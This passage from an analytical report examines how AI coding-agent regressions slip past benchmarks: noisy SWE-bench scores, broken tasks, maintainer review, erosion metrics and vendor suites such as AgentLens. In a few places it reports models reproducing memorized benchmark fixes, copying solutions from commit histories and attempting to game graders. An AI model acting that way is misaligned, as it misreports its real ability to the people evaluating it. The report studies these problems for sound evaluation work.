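Some of the paper's figures also conflict. One section gives the rise in token use as 52% for release 0.1.5 and 131% for release 0.3.0, while another gives 139% and 182%. Release 0.5.0, the main example of a harmful change to the model interface, has a resolve rate of 27% in one passage and 32.5% in another. The second passage gives the rate before the fall as 39.4%, which is higher than the peak the paper reports for the entire series. The example needs checking against the raw data.

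It still makes sense to carefully test changes to the model interface and context management, because those components control what the model reads. The discarded reasoning in Claude Code and the repeated compaction in Codex were both faults in context handling.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one harness with one model, and that a stronger model might handle a longer prompt better. They also inspected only the project's public tests. Alibaba may run private evaluations before each release, so the study shows only that the public tests would not have stopped these changes, not that nobody measured them.

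### Real requests are shorter and vaguer

A test can run the same product that users run but give it tasks unlike theirs. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared the opening requests of 718 real sessions with 1,229 problem statements from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. In 88% of the real requests, the user stated only the problem or the feature they wanted, sometimes with a little context such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark problem statements were that sparse. The rest usually added details such as how to reproduce the bug or what the program should do instead.

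*Saving SWE-Bench*, an earlier paper by Microsoft researchers, rewrote benchmark tasks to resemble developers' real messages. Kim and colleagues point out that the rewriting changed several properties of a request at once, which makes it hard to know which of them mattered. They made versions of 381 tasks that varied content and style separately. They tested seven models on the original tasks and on one realistic version of each, then compared further versions on four of those models, with three runs every time.

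With realistic requests, the resolve rate fell by 6.4 points on average, with drops of 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for new features. Casual wording made no significant difference. For bug fixes, stating the correct behavior helped most, raising the resolve rate by about 8 points. Steps to reproduce the bug and details of the user's computer had no measurable benefit.

A regression test gives the old and new versions the same requests, so it can still compare them even if both would score lower on realistic requests. The comparison could mislead if a change hurts performance more on vague requests than on detailed ones. Lower reasoning effort might do that, since a vague request leaves the agent to work out from the code what the user probably wants. Nobody seems to have tested this on two releases of the same product, but models do differ in this way. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 8 points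 on realistic requests and MiMo V2.5 Pro lost 5, which reversed their order. Two versions of a harness could differ by as much.

This experiment also left out the strongest models and used a fixed harness, mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. The agent couldn't ask the user for missing information, but that matters less because Claude Code stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns in the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected.

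SWE-bench also differs from real use in the kind of work it tests, since most of its tasks are bug fixes. In Anthropic's sample, fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. Operating software, such as deploying or configuring it, grew from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to 20%. In the public logs, the most common specific request was to explain existing code. An update could make Claude Code worse at any of these other tasks without changing its SWE-bench score.

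Even benchmarks of the same type of work can be poor substitutes for each other. Shayanfar and colleagues compared five benchmarks by how widely each task's reference solution spreads over a project, how much of it is new code, and how central and complex the affected code is. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these measures. Most SWE-bench fixes change a single file, and agents tended to fail more often on more widely spread changes. A company whose customers make broad changes to large projects needs such tasks in its regression tests.

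Several benchmarks from 2026 replace the single instruction with a conversation. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user works with the agent to refine the goal and the code. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) initially gives the agent an incomplete description of the problem, so the agent has to solve it through dialogue. *SWE-Together* (2026) uses coding sessions that developers donated. *UserSWE* (2026) tested eleven agents with simulated users whose habits come from 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant.

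These benchmarks test conditions that SWE-bench doesn't, such as a correction halfway through the work, but they are expensive. *UserSWE* reruns its tests after every turn, and the cost limited it to 72 tasks, so detecting a small drop in performance would take many repetitions. Each task covers a single piece of maintenance, which may end before the agent ever compacts the conversation. Simulated users normally reply at once, so a session wouldn't sit idle for an hour unless the designers added a pause.

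### Scoring model and harness together

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, scores whole agents in its Coding Agent Index. Each combination of model, harness and settings gets its own row. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes version 2.1, from November 2026, which averages three benchmarks with three attempts at each task:

- **Code changes:** 132 tasks, scored on whether a project's maintainers would accept the result.
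- **Terminal work:** the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.1.
- **Questions about code:** 124 questions that require the agent to trace how a project works.

This is much closer to what customers use than a model in a fixed harness. The questions about code cover the most common specific request in the public logs. The index also reports tokens, cost and running time, so it could reveal that an agent had become slower or more wasteful while still solving as many tasks.

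Artificial Analysis's evaluation would still have missed some of the documented faults. It lists each reasoning setting in a separate row. When Anthropic changed Claude Code's default from high effort to medium in March 2026, the scores in both rows would have stayed the same, even though most customers were switched to the lower setting. A regression test has to run the product with its default settings.

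A fault could also go unnoticed in the cost figures. Artificial Analysis generally estimates cost from the number of tokens and the model's typical cache hit rate (the share of the prompt that the server doesn't have to process again), rather than the rate during the test. This makes comparisons between agents fairer, since the rate in a single test can be unrepresentative. But the discarded-reasoning bug cost customers money by preventing the server from reusing its cached work, so an agent with such a bug could look almost as cheap as before.

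The index is also hard to follow over time. It went through eight versions between May and November 2026, and most of them changed the tasks or the grading. Because the three benchmarks count equally, a 3-point drop on one lowers the index by only one point. The methodology has no schedule for retesting an agent after an update. These choices suit a buyer who wants to compare current products. To detect regressions, Artificial Analysis would have to run successive releases through the same version of the tests, which would need to include some long and interrupted sessions.

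### Replaying known faults

A company could check how good its tests are by running them on faults it already knows about. Engineers would run the test suite on the faulty and repaired versions and count how many faults it detects. The people analyzing the results would not be told which version is which. Engineers would also include pairs of identical versions to count false alarms. Programmers do something similar in mutation testing, where they put small errors into a program to check that its tests fail.

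Much of what is needed to reproduce these faults already exists. Anthropic fixed the bug that discarded reasoning in Claude Code 2.1.101 and removed the word limit in 2.1.116, according to devtake's *Anthropic admits three Claude Code bugs quietly tanked quality for six weeks*. Installing an older version may not be enough to bring back its faults, because some of Claude Code's behavior depends on Anthropic's servers. Changing one setting reproduces the lower reasoning effort. Codex is open source, so anyone can build it with and without the fix for the environment variables. Only the companies can reproduce the serving faults, for example by loading the old configuration onto an isolated machine.

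Testing Qwen Code release 0.0.11 would be an easy first step. Ben Sghaier and colleagues left it out of their experiment because a bug had severely restricted the agent's access to its tools, a serious regression in a product that people could install. Running it through the same 50 tasks would show whether the experiment could detect even an obvious fault.

With hindsight, anyone can write a test that catches a known bug, such as one with an hour's pause for the bug disclosed in April 2026. A fairer exercise would build the suite from faults known by a certain date and try it on faults found later. By the end of October 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had reason to test live routing, every type of hardware and repeated compaction. A suite built on those lessons and run on the public products with default settings would have been exposed to the lower reasoning effort and the word limit, and perhaps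 to the fault of January 2026. It would probably have missed the discarded reasoning and the deleted environment variables, because nothing in the earlier cases pointed to idle sessions or to computers that depend on LD_LIBRARY_PATH. It would have caught the excessive usage in Codex only if somebody had thought to record the usage allowance.

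## Does a passing patch mean good work for the user?

SWE-bench and similar benchmarks grade a patch by running the project's own tests. Even a company that tests exactly what its customers use, often enough to overcome the noise, learns only the resolve rate, which is the share of tasks where the patch passes. This is a poor estimate of useful work because tests can fail a good patch or pass one that the project's developers would send back. Whether these mistakes hide a regression depends on how they change from one version to the next.

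### OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose the ones that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they raised. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), or about 16% of the benchmark. If a correct patch could never pass any of those 82, a model that wrote only correct patches would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

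OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of that benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents built on Codex then ran the tests and read the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 tasks were broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers separately reviewed each suspicious task and counted 249 broken ones (34.1%). *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws OpenAI's recommendation.

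The flaws in SWE-bench Pro are mainly of four kinds, and Verified has some of the same ones:

- Overly strict tests depend on details that a correct solution needn't share. In a Verified task from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, the tests import a function named get_annotation, which the task description never mentions. A patch that does the same job under another name fails.
- Underspecified prompts leave out something the tests require. A Verified task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but the developers' original patch fixed three, and its tests cover them all. An agent that fixes only the bug in the description fails.
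- Low-coverage tests check too little. In a Pro task from the forum software NodeBB, people should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address.
- Misleading prompts point the agent toward the wrong behavior or contradict the tests. Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, once had a bug that made "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The tests in one Pro task expect the buggy behavior, so a correct solution fails.

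Both audits were better at finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too lax. OpenAI chose Verified tasks that o3 often failed, which mostly left out tasks with lax tests because o3 would usually have passed them. On Pro, the engineers reviewed only the tasks the filter had flagged. Even so, they judged low coverage to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Lax tests are probably more common than either audit found.

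OpenAI may also have had an interest in the result. Writing about GPT-5.6 a day after the Pro audit appeared, Willison suggested that the new model's launch might explain the audit's timing. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that outsiders can't check the audit task by task because OpenAI didn't publish its labels. But OpenAI wasn't alone in losing confidence in the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped it after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

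### Remembered answers

The top score on SWE-bench Pro, 80.3%, is suspiciously high. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves all the others gets only 70%, so the top model must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Low-coverage tests explain part of this. But even if the model passed every task with such tests, it must have passed at least 26 other broken tasks by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'. It could have guessed what the tests required from the project's conventions, or seen the answers before.

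AI companies train models on public code, which includes the projects that these benchmarks come from. When the tasks or their solutions end up in the training data, the benchmark is contaminated. OpenAI first noticed this in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks, from the web framework Django, check for a parameter called edit_only that the task description doesn't explicitly require. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

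OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every Verified task, over up to 15 turns, to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 was given a fragment of one task's description and named the method that the developers had changed and the condition they had added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another project's code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced a task's description and fix from its ID. GPT-5 had access to the solutions, so another model checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

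This is convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI didn't publish how many of the 500 each model could recall. On Pro, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic now mention memorization in footnotes to their own benchmark scores. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, has found leaked solutions and attempts to game the grader in its own agent evaluations.

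### What maintainers would merge

An open-source project's maintainers are the developers who decide whether to merge a patch into its code. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often maintainers would accept patches written by AI. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

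Maintainers disagree with one another and change their minds, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the pass rate on average, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing patches. The adjustment is uncertain because the 68% is based on only 47 human patches. Its margin of error is about ±13 points, which METR's error estimate leaves out. With that included, the gap could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 30 points, which is still large.

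Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem, had bugs, or broke unrelated code. Others worked but had poor code quality, for example because they were too long or didn't follow the project's standards. A user would probably notice a broken feature right away, but messy code might cause no trouble until someone had to change it.

METR cautions that better prompting or a second round might fix many of the faults, since the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers normally revise a patch after review. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks, and they may have recognized some of the human patches. The study used one harness, and its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so it doesn't measure how large the gap is for the models of late 2026.

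The study's comparisons between models matter more for regressions than the average gap does. The models passed nearly the same number of the 95 tasks: 60 for Claude Opus 4, 61 for GPT-5 and 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But METR found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than the Claude models', and that most of the improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. If an update took a product back from Sonnet 4.5's standard to Opus 4's, the pass rate would fall by only about 3 points, which a single run of the benchmark couldn't distinguish from chance.

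METR also found that the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate. This is much weaker evidence that the error is changing over time, because the difference was only marginally significant and fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that led the field when released.

### Grading more than correctness

FrontierCode, from Cognition, tries to turn a maintainer's judgment into a repeatable test. For each task, a maintainer writes a list of criteria and marks as "blockers" the ones a patch must meet to be merged. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

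Ordinary tests check whether the code works, and other checks cover what such tests leave out:

- The grader runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code. They should fail there, because a test that passes with the bug still present doesn't detect it.
- Limits on the files and the number of lines that the patch may change catch needless edits.
- A language model adapts the reference tests when a valid solution uses different names, which addresses the problem in the Pylint task.
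- A language model also reads the patch and judges qualities such as whether it follows the project's conventions.

One task in a C++ project was to send every warning through a new function called LOG_WARNING. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but wrote the remaining lines directly to the standard error stream. The output was identical, so a test of the output would pass. But if somebody later made LOG_WARNING write to a file, the remaining lines would still go to standard error. The maintainer had made this a blocker.

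Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October, with larger tasks, 43% more blockers and more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug everywhere it occurs. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. The order below them changed. SWE-2 had been third on version 1.1 with 50.0%, ahead of Grok 4.7 with 47.6%, but on version 2.0 it scored 23.9% and Grok scored 28.6%. Because the tasks changed along with the criteria, these figures don't show how much of the reversal came from stricter grading.

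Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, keeps its benchmark's tasks private to avoid contamination. It claims 81% fewer grading errors than SWE-bench Pro, though another passage of the same announcement applies the 81% only to bad solutions that pass. Ganhotra calls for "no leaderboard without an audit trail", including for companies' private benchmarks. The trail would cover what reviewers removed, which unstated details the tests depend on, and what the benchmark's makers did about leaks. Cognition describes its review process at length, but outsiders can't inspect the tasks to check the result. Keeping tasks private also doesn't prevent every kind of cheating. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that version of the benchmark gave zero to runs in which the agent had looked up a source containing the solution.

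Language models are also unreliable judges of code. Sebastian (2026), in *If coding is solved, what now?*, points out that a model comparing two solutions may change its preference if someone renames them, although larger models do this less. Graders can reduce the problem by asking narrow questions, as FrontierCode does, or by using several judges. Senior SWE-Bench, which scores whether solutions are "tasteful" as well as correct, switched to a panel of judge models in July 2026 to reduce variation in its results (Ehrenberg, 2026). The three top-scoring models then tied at 34.7%. A team that uses such a benchmark to check releases also has to keep the same judges, because changing them could look like a change in the product.

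### Extending the agent's own code

A user who accepts a patch will probably ask for more changes later, and the agent will then have to build on its own earlier work. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 36 programming problems that grow in stages, with 196 stages in total. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add other languages, searches based on the structure of the code, and automatic fixes. An agent that builds Python into every part of its first version has to rewrite much of it later. The files carry over between stages but the conversation doesn't, so the benchmark wouldn't expose a fault like the repeated compaction in Codex.

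The researchers use two measures of code quality that need no AI judge. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match a list of wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions:

mass of a function = CC × √SLOC

erosion = total mass of functions with CC above 10 / total mass of all functions

Here CC, cyclomatic complexity, is the number of independent paths through the function, and SLOC is its number of lines. A function with 20 paths and 100 lines has a mass of 200. If the rest of the program is ten small functions with 2 paths and 9 lines each, their masses are 6 each and 60 together. The erosion is then 200/260, or 77%.

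The study tested 15 models in harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex. None completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of stages under strict scoring, which also counts every test from earlier stages. Erosion increased during 77% of attempts and averaged 0.68, compared with 0.34 in 473 open-source Python projects written by humans. The comparison is a little unfair because the models' programs were small and new, while the human projects were established. Still, erosion increased in only 53% of the human projects, and much more slowly.

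Another experiment changed only the instructions, which now told the agents to avoid a list of common habits that make code bloated. With GPT-5.3 Codex, the strict pass rate was 11.2% with or without these instructions, but they reduced erosion from 0.64 to 0.42. A company that deleted such instructions from its system prompt could therefore make its agent's code much more tangled without changing the strict pass rate.

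With GPT-5.5, the instructions cut erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the strict pass rate fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. A release gate based on the pass rate alone might have blocked the instructions. The drop in pass rate could be due to chance, since it is only about 1.7 standard errors even if we treat the stages as independent.

It is less clear how much erosion matters to users. The instructions lowered the strict pass rate by 2.4 points on average, but if erosion quickly made software harder to extend, agents with tidier code should have passed more of the later stages. The problems have only three to eight stages, so the harm may take longer to appear, or it may fall mainly on people who have to read the code. An agent could also improve its score just by splitting one big function into pieces. An increase in erosion after an update is a good reason to inspect the code, but it doesn't prove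 that the product got worse.

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard had results for newer models by November 2026. Several of them ran at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Model and harness | Effort | Strict pass rate | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, Claude Code | Medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Opus 5.5, Claude Code | Extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
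| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | Medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | Extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | Medium | 15.3% | 0.79 | 0.39 | $1.25 |
| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.75 | 0.36 | $2.64 |
| Fable 5.1, Claude Code | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |

Opus 5.5 passed slightly more stages at medium effort than at extra high, for about a quarter of the cost, but its code at medium was considerably more eroded and more verbose. Anyone looking only at stages passed and cost would miss this and choose medium as the default. Anthropic made a similar change in March 2026, with an older model and a smaller step in effort, and users complained. Effort made little difference to GPT-6 Sol's code, however. The two GPT-6 Astra results come from different versions of Codex, so effort may not explain all of the gap between them.

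### When a wrong score still gives a right comparison

A benchmark can overstate how much useful work an agent does and still detect a decline, provided that its errors don't change between versions. Similarly, a scale that always reads two kilograms too high can still show weight gain.

Suppose a share q of an agent's patches are acceptable. The tests wrongly fail a share a of the acceptable patches and wrongly pass a share b of the unacceptable ones. Then

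pass rate = q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b

and, if a and b stay the same,

change in pass rate = (1 − a − b) × change in q.

When the share of acceptable patches falls, the pass rate also falls, but by less. In METR's study, the average pass rate was about 56% and the adjusted acceptance rate about 32%. If the tests never failed an acceptable patch, as METR assumes, they passed about 35% of the unacceptable ones. A 10-point fall in the acceptance rate would then lower the pass rate by only 6.5 points, and detecting it would take about 2.4 times as many attempts. The extra attempts would be inconvenient, but a company could afford them.

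The formula stops working when an update harms something the tests don't measure. Suppose the agent starts duplicating code instead of reusing what exists. The patches that become unacceptable all still pass the tests, so b rises as q falls and the pass rate doesn't change. Running more attempts wouldn't reveal the harm. GPT-5.3 Codex's results with and without the extra instructions look much like this.

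Impossible tasks cause a milder problem. MarginLab's tracker gives Claude Code 50 SWE-bench Pro tasks a day. If 15 of them were impossible to pass, only the other 35 could show a decline. The tracker's baseline of 58% is 29 passes, which would be 83% of those 35. If that rate fell by 10 points, the overall score would fall by only 7, and attempts at the 15 impossible tasks would waste $30 to $45 a day at API prices. The number of impossible tasks is probably below 15, since the best models pass at least a third of Pro's broken tasks. Tasks with low-coverage tests also shrink the measured drop, because the agent keeps passing them until it becomes very bad.

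The tester can remove tasks that no version ever passes. This also gives a better estimate of the noise, because tasks that always fail add no random variation to the score. If the tracker reuses the same 50 tasks and 15 are impossible, the daily margin of error is at most about ±9 points, not the ±14 given by the usual formula.

Remembered answers can hide a loss of ability, since a harness fault may lower scores mainly on unfamiliar tasks. If the agent remembered the answers to half the tasks, a 10-point drop on the other half would lower the overall score by only 5 points.

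Contamination can also cause a false alarm. If a company switches to a new model that was trained on fewer of the answers, the score may fall even though the new model is just as good on customers' projects. The same could happen if a harness update stopped the agent from reading a project's commit history, where some agents had been finding solutions. A harness update that keeps the same model carries less of this risk than a model change, because it doesn't change what the model has memorized.

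### How to find out how often each problem occurs

Maintainers could review passing patches from two versions of the same product without knowing which version wrote them. Claude Code at high and medium effort would be a good first pair, since customers noticed that difference. If maintainers accept half of the passing patches from one version, detecting a fall to 40% in the other takes about 390 passing patches from each. That is more than METR's reviewers read for all five models, though comparing two patches for the same task side by side should need fewer. The same reviews would show whether erosion, verbosity or FrontierCode's criteria correlate with the maintainers' judgment. If they do, a company could use these measures on every release, since they take less work than maintainer review.

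To help address the problem of impossible tasks, OpenAI could publish its label for each task in both audits, as Ganhotra wants. Anyone with stored results could then recalculate old scores without the broken tasks, with almost no work. MarginLab could check how many of its 50 tasks OpenAI labeled broken and whether the January 2026 alert would still have occurred without them.

Measuring the effect of memory requires deliberately damaging the agent, for example by disabling its file search. The damaged and normal versions would both attempt old public tasks and new tasks written after the model's training ended, with the two sets matched so that the normal version passes the same number of each. If disabling the search lowers the score by 20 points on the new tasks but only 10 on the old ones, the old benchmark shows only about half of the damage.

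## Can tests built for one product catch what benchmarks miss?

A company that makes a coding agent knows which tools its harness offers and which mistakes its customers have reported, and it can write tests for both. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Explyt have all described such tests. Some of these tests have exposed faults that a resolve rate would hide, but they are much better at catching harms already described than new ones.

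### Hard suites and easy suites

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published in January 2026, separates capability suites from regression suites. A capability suite contains tasks the agent struggles with, so its pass rate should start low. A regression suite contains tasks the agent already handles, so its pass rate should be nearly 100%, and a decline means something broke. Once the agent reliably solves a capability task, developers can move it to the regression suite and keep running it. The video-editing company Descript regularly runs one suite of each kind.

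An easy suite also needs fewer runs to detect a drop of the same size. Miller's sample-size formula gives about 580 runs per version to detect a fall in pass rate from 98% to 95%, compared with 4,300 for a fall from 58% to 55%.

That comparison assumes that a fault takes three points off both suites, and many faults don't. Suppose a bug crashes 3% of sessions at random. It takes almost three points off the easy suite but less than two off the harder one, because many of the crashed attempts at hard tasks would have failed anyway. A slight loss of ability, by contrast, takes more points off the harder suite. The Rasch model, a standard formula from educational testing, gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. It sets the chance of solving a task at

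p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ is the agent's ability and β is the difficulty of the task.

| Fault | Easy suite | Runs per version | Medium suite | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash in 3% of sessions | 98% to 95.1% | 600 | 58% to 56.3% | 12,700 |
| Slightly lower ability on every task | 98% to 97.7% | 50,000 | 58% to 55% | 4,300 |

A regression suite therefore detects broken parts well but is very poor at detecting a mild general decline, such as lower reasoning effort might cause. A team that graduates every task and keeps only the easy ones will no longer be able to detect such a decline, so it needs to keep some tasks that the agent solves about half the time.

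Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. With 50 tasks and one run of each, a team can reliably detect a fall in the pass rate from 98% to roughly 82%. Few updates to a mature product cause a drop that large, and Anthropic says mature agents may need larger and harder test suites.

A task with a broken grader is also easier to spot in an easy regression suite, because it fails every time while most other tasks pass. On a hard benchmark, it looks like any other task the agent can't do. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, at first scored only 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench, partly because a grader that expected 96.124991 rejected 96.12. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed such problems and used a less restrictive harness.

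Anthropic also advises testing both where a behavior should occur and where it shouldn't. When it tested web search in its Claude app, it used questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. Tests of reply length also need both kinds of cases. A suite that rewarded only brevity would have favored the word limit that Anthropic withdrew from Claude Code in April 2026.

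### Tests of a single behavior

When the score on a large benchmark moves by a few points, developers often can't tell why. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) recommend adding short tests that each check one observable action. One example test gives the agent a question about the weather in Mountain View, California, and passes if the agent calls its web-search tool. Other tests could check whether the agent validates a build file after changing it, or asks a question when a request is vague. Mullen and Gunderman suggest starting from a mistake the agent made recently.

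Google's command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI, has the kind of suite that Ben Sghaier and colleagues found missing from Qwen Code's public repository. According to Gemini CLI's *Behavioral Evaluations & EDK Guide*, each new test starts with the label USUALLY_PASSES, and its writer must run it at least three times. Maintainers can promote it to ALWAYS_PASSES once it is stable in nightly runs. The nightly runs matter more than the initial three, because a test that fails one time in five will pass three times in a row about half the time. Under the guide, test writers also may not restrict the agent's tools, so the tests run with the default set that customers have.

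Google and Anthropic differ somewhat on whether to test the agent's steps or only its results. Anthropic considers it too rigid to require a particular sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's author didn't expect. Google's Mullen and Gunderman would require a specific step only for simple tasks with one good solution, and would have a judge model grade complex tasks. Checking steps is worth some false alarms when a step can hurt the user, as when Codex deleted a file before rewriting it.

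Mullen and Gunderman advise against blocking a change because of one failed run, since a run can fail by chance. They prefer to run the tests in batches and watch the overall pass rates. This avoids needless delays, but the team may accept a harmful change before the trend becomes clear.

They also suggest letting a model rewrite its own system prompt until a failing test passes, while the other tests check for side effects. After many rounds, the prompt will fit those tests unusually well, so a good score will be weaker evidence of performance on other work. A team that does this should keep some tests out of the rewriting process.

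### How AgentLens reviews a session

AgentLens, the benchmark that Explyt built for its coding assistant, tests whole sessions. Podivilov and colleagues describe the process:

1. Explyt's developers asked programmers what work they had done that day or the day before, and turned the answers into scenarios. They added common kinds of work that the interviews had missed, using anonymized summaries of chats from users who had agreed to this. The public set has 16 scenarios, all in Java.
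2. A language model plays the user, with two personalities for each scenario. The default user is relaxed and intervenes only when the agent has clearly failed. The "toxic" user is frustrated and sometimes rude but never gives misleading instructions. Each version of the agent therefore goes through 32 sessions.
3. Software makes formal checks, such as whether the project's tests pass and whether the agent changed only the files it was allowed to. A session passes only if it meets every check.
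4. A judge model, GPT-5.4, reads the trajectory and scores five dimensions: the end result, compliance with instructions, pitfalls (such as unproductive loops or stopping too early), pleasantness, and use of tools. It also writes a review that points to the evidence for each score.
5. The system records telemetry, including cost, waiting times, the cache hit rate, the success rate of each tool, and how the session ended.
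6. A quality index from 0 to 100 averages the five judged scores and the share of sessions that passed the formal checks. In scheduled runs, a judge also compares each session with the matching one from a reference version, one dimension at a time.

The telemetry would have shown the extra cost of Claude Code's discarded-reasoning bug, but only in a scenario with an hour's pause.

### What AgentLens can detect

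Podivilov and colleagues ran the open model GLM-5.1 through the benchmark five times to measure the noise. The index averaged 67.28, with a standard deviation of 0.94. With that much noise, comparing one run of each version would reliably detect a drop of about 3.7 points or more.

Five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise, so the smallest change the test can reliably detect could be anywhere from about 2 to 11 points. The formal checks suggest somewhat more noise than the five totals do. In 16 of the 32 sessions, the agent passed in some runs and failed in others. Even without any variation in the judge's scores, that inconsistency should move the index by about one point between runs.

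The index also dilutes a problem that affects a single dimension. If pleasantness falls by 10 points and nothing else changes, the index falls by only 1.7. Maintainers have to look at the separate scores to notice such a change.

One comparison suggests that the reviews can expose a serving fault that a pass rate misses. GLM-5.1's review score was 67.3 on Explyt's own server but 60.6 through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to other companies' servers. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. More sessions passed the formal checks through OpenRouter (80.6% vs. 72.5%), so a team looking only at pass rates would have chosen the version with the worse reviews.

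The written reviews also showed why Kimi K2.6 came last, with an index of 28.1. From the score alone, the model would have looked weak. But in 20 of 21 reviews of its tool use, the judge reported badly formed tool requests, which Podivilov and colleagues traced to a fault in how OpenRouter processed them.

Their example of a regression in their own product is a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of simultaneous operations. It occurred when the agent called several tools at once, and it left little trace in the final answer. The judge named the crash in its review of pitfalls, and the record of how the session ended confirmed it. But in the same review, the judge rated the version with the crash better on four of five points. The comparison score therefore can't have revealed the crash, and somebody had to read the text of the review.

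The alert that accompanied this review had a p-value of 0.089, so the usual 5% threshold would have suppressed it. A looser threshold catches more regressions but causes more false alarms. At a 10% threshold, five comparisons a night would produce an average of one significant difference by chance every two nights.

AgentLens ranks models differently from most public benchmarks. Two of its eleven correlations with public benchmarks were negative, and the strongest was 0.82, with APEX-Agents-AA, which also tests agents. Podivilov and colleagues conclude that AgentLens measures a quality that the public benchmarks miss. That may be true, but each correlation is based on only seven to eleven models, and the most negative, −0.41, would arise by chance about one time in five.

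The five judged dimensions also may not measure five different things. Across models, the correlations between them ranged from 0.68 to 0.96, as one would expect if the judge formed a general impression and based every score on it. Podivilov and colleagues divided each score by the index to remove this common factor, and the correlations mostly disappeared. But the divided scores have a fixed sum, so if one rises, others must fall. Six equally variable numbers with a fixed sum have an average correlation of −0.2 even if they are otherwise unrelated, and the average in the paper is about −0.16.

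The most important missing evidence is a formal study of whether the judge agrees with people. In small internal trials, the judge seemed to agree with Explyt's annotators at least as well as they agreed with one another, but Podivilov and colleagues don't treat these trials as conclusive. They also tested whether judges favor models from their own family. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged the same sessions by both models and picked different winners in 23% of comparisons. In 18% of all comparisons, each preferred the model from its own family, and in the remaining 5%, each preferred the other's. Pleasantness accounted for half of the net bias. The bias matters little when both versions of a product use the same model, but it could distort the comparison when an update switches to another company's model.

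A single run with Claude Opus 4.7 can cost more than $100, so a team could afford to test one version every night but not to repeat the run hundreds of times.

### Removing one line of the prompt at a time

If a suite shows that a new system prompt is worse, the team still has to find the line responsible. Anthropic's engineers traced the regression to the word limit by ablation, removing one line at a time and rerunning the tests.

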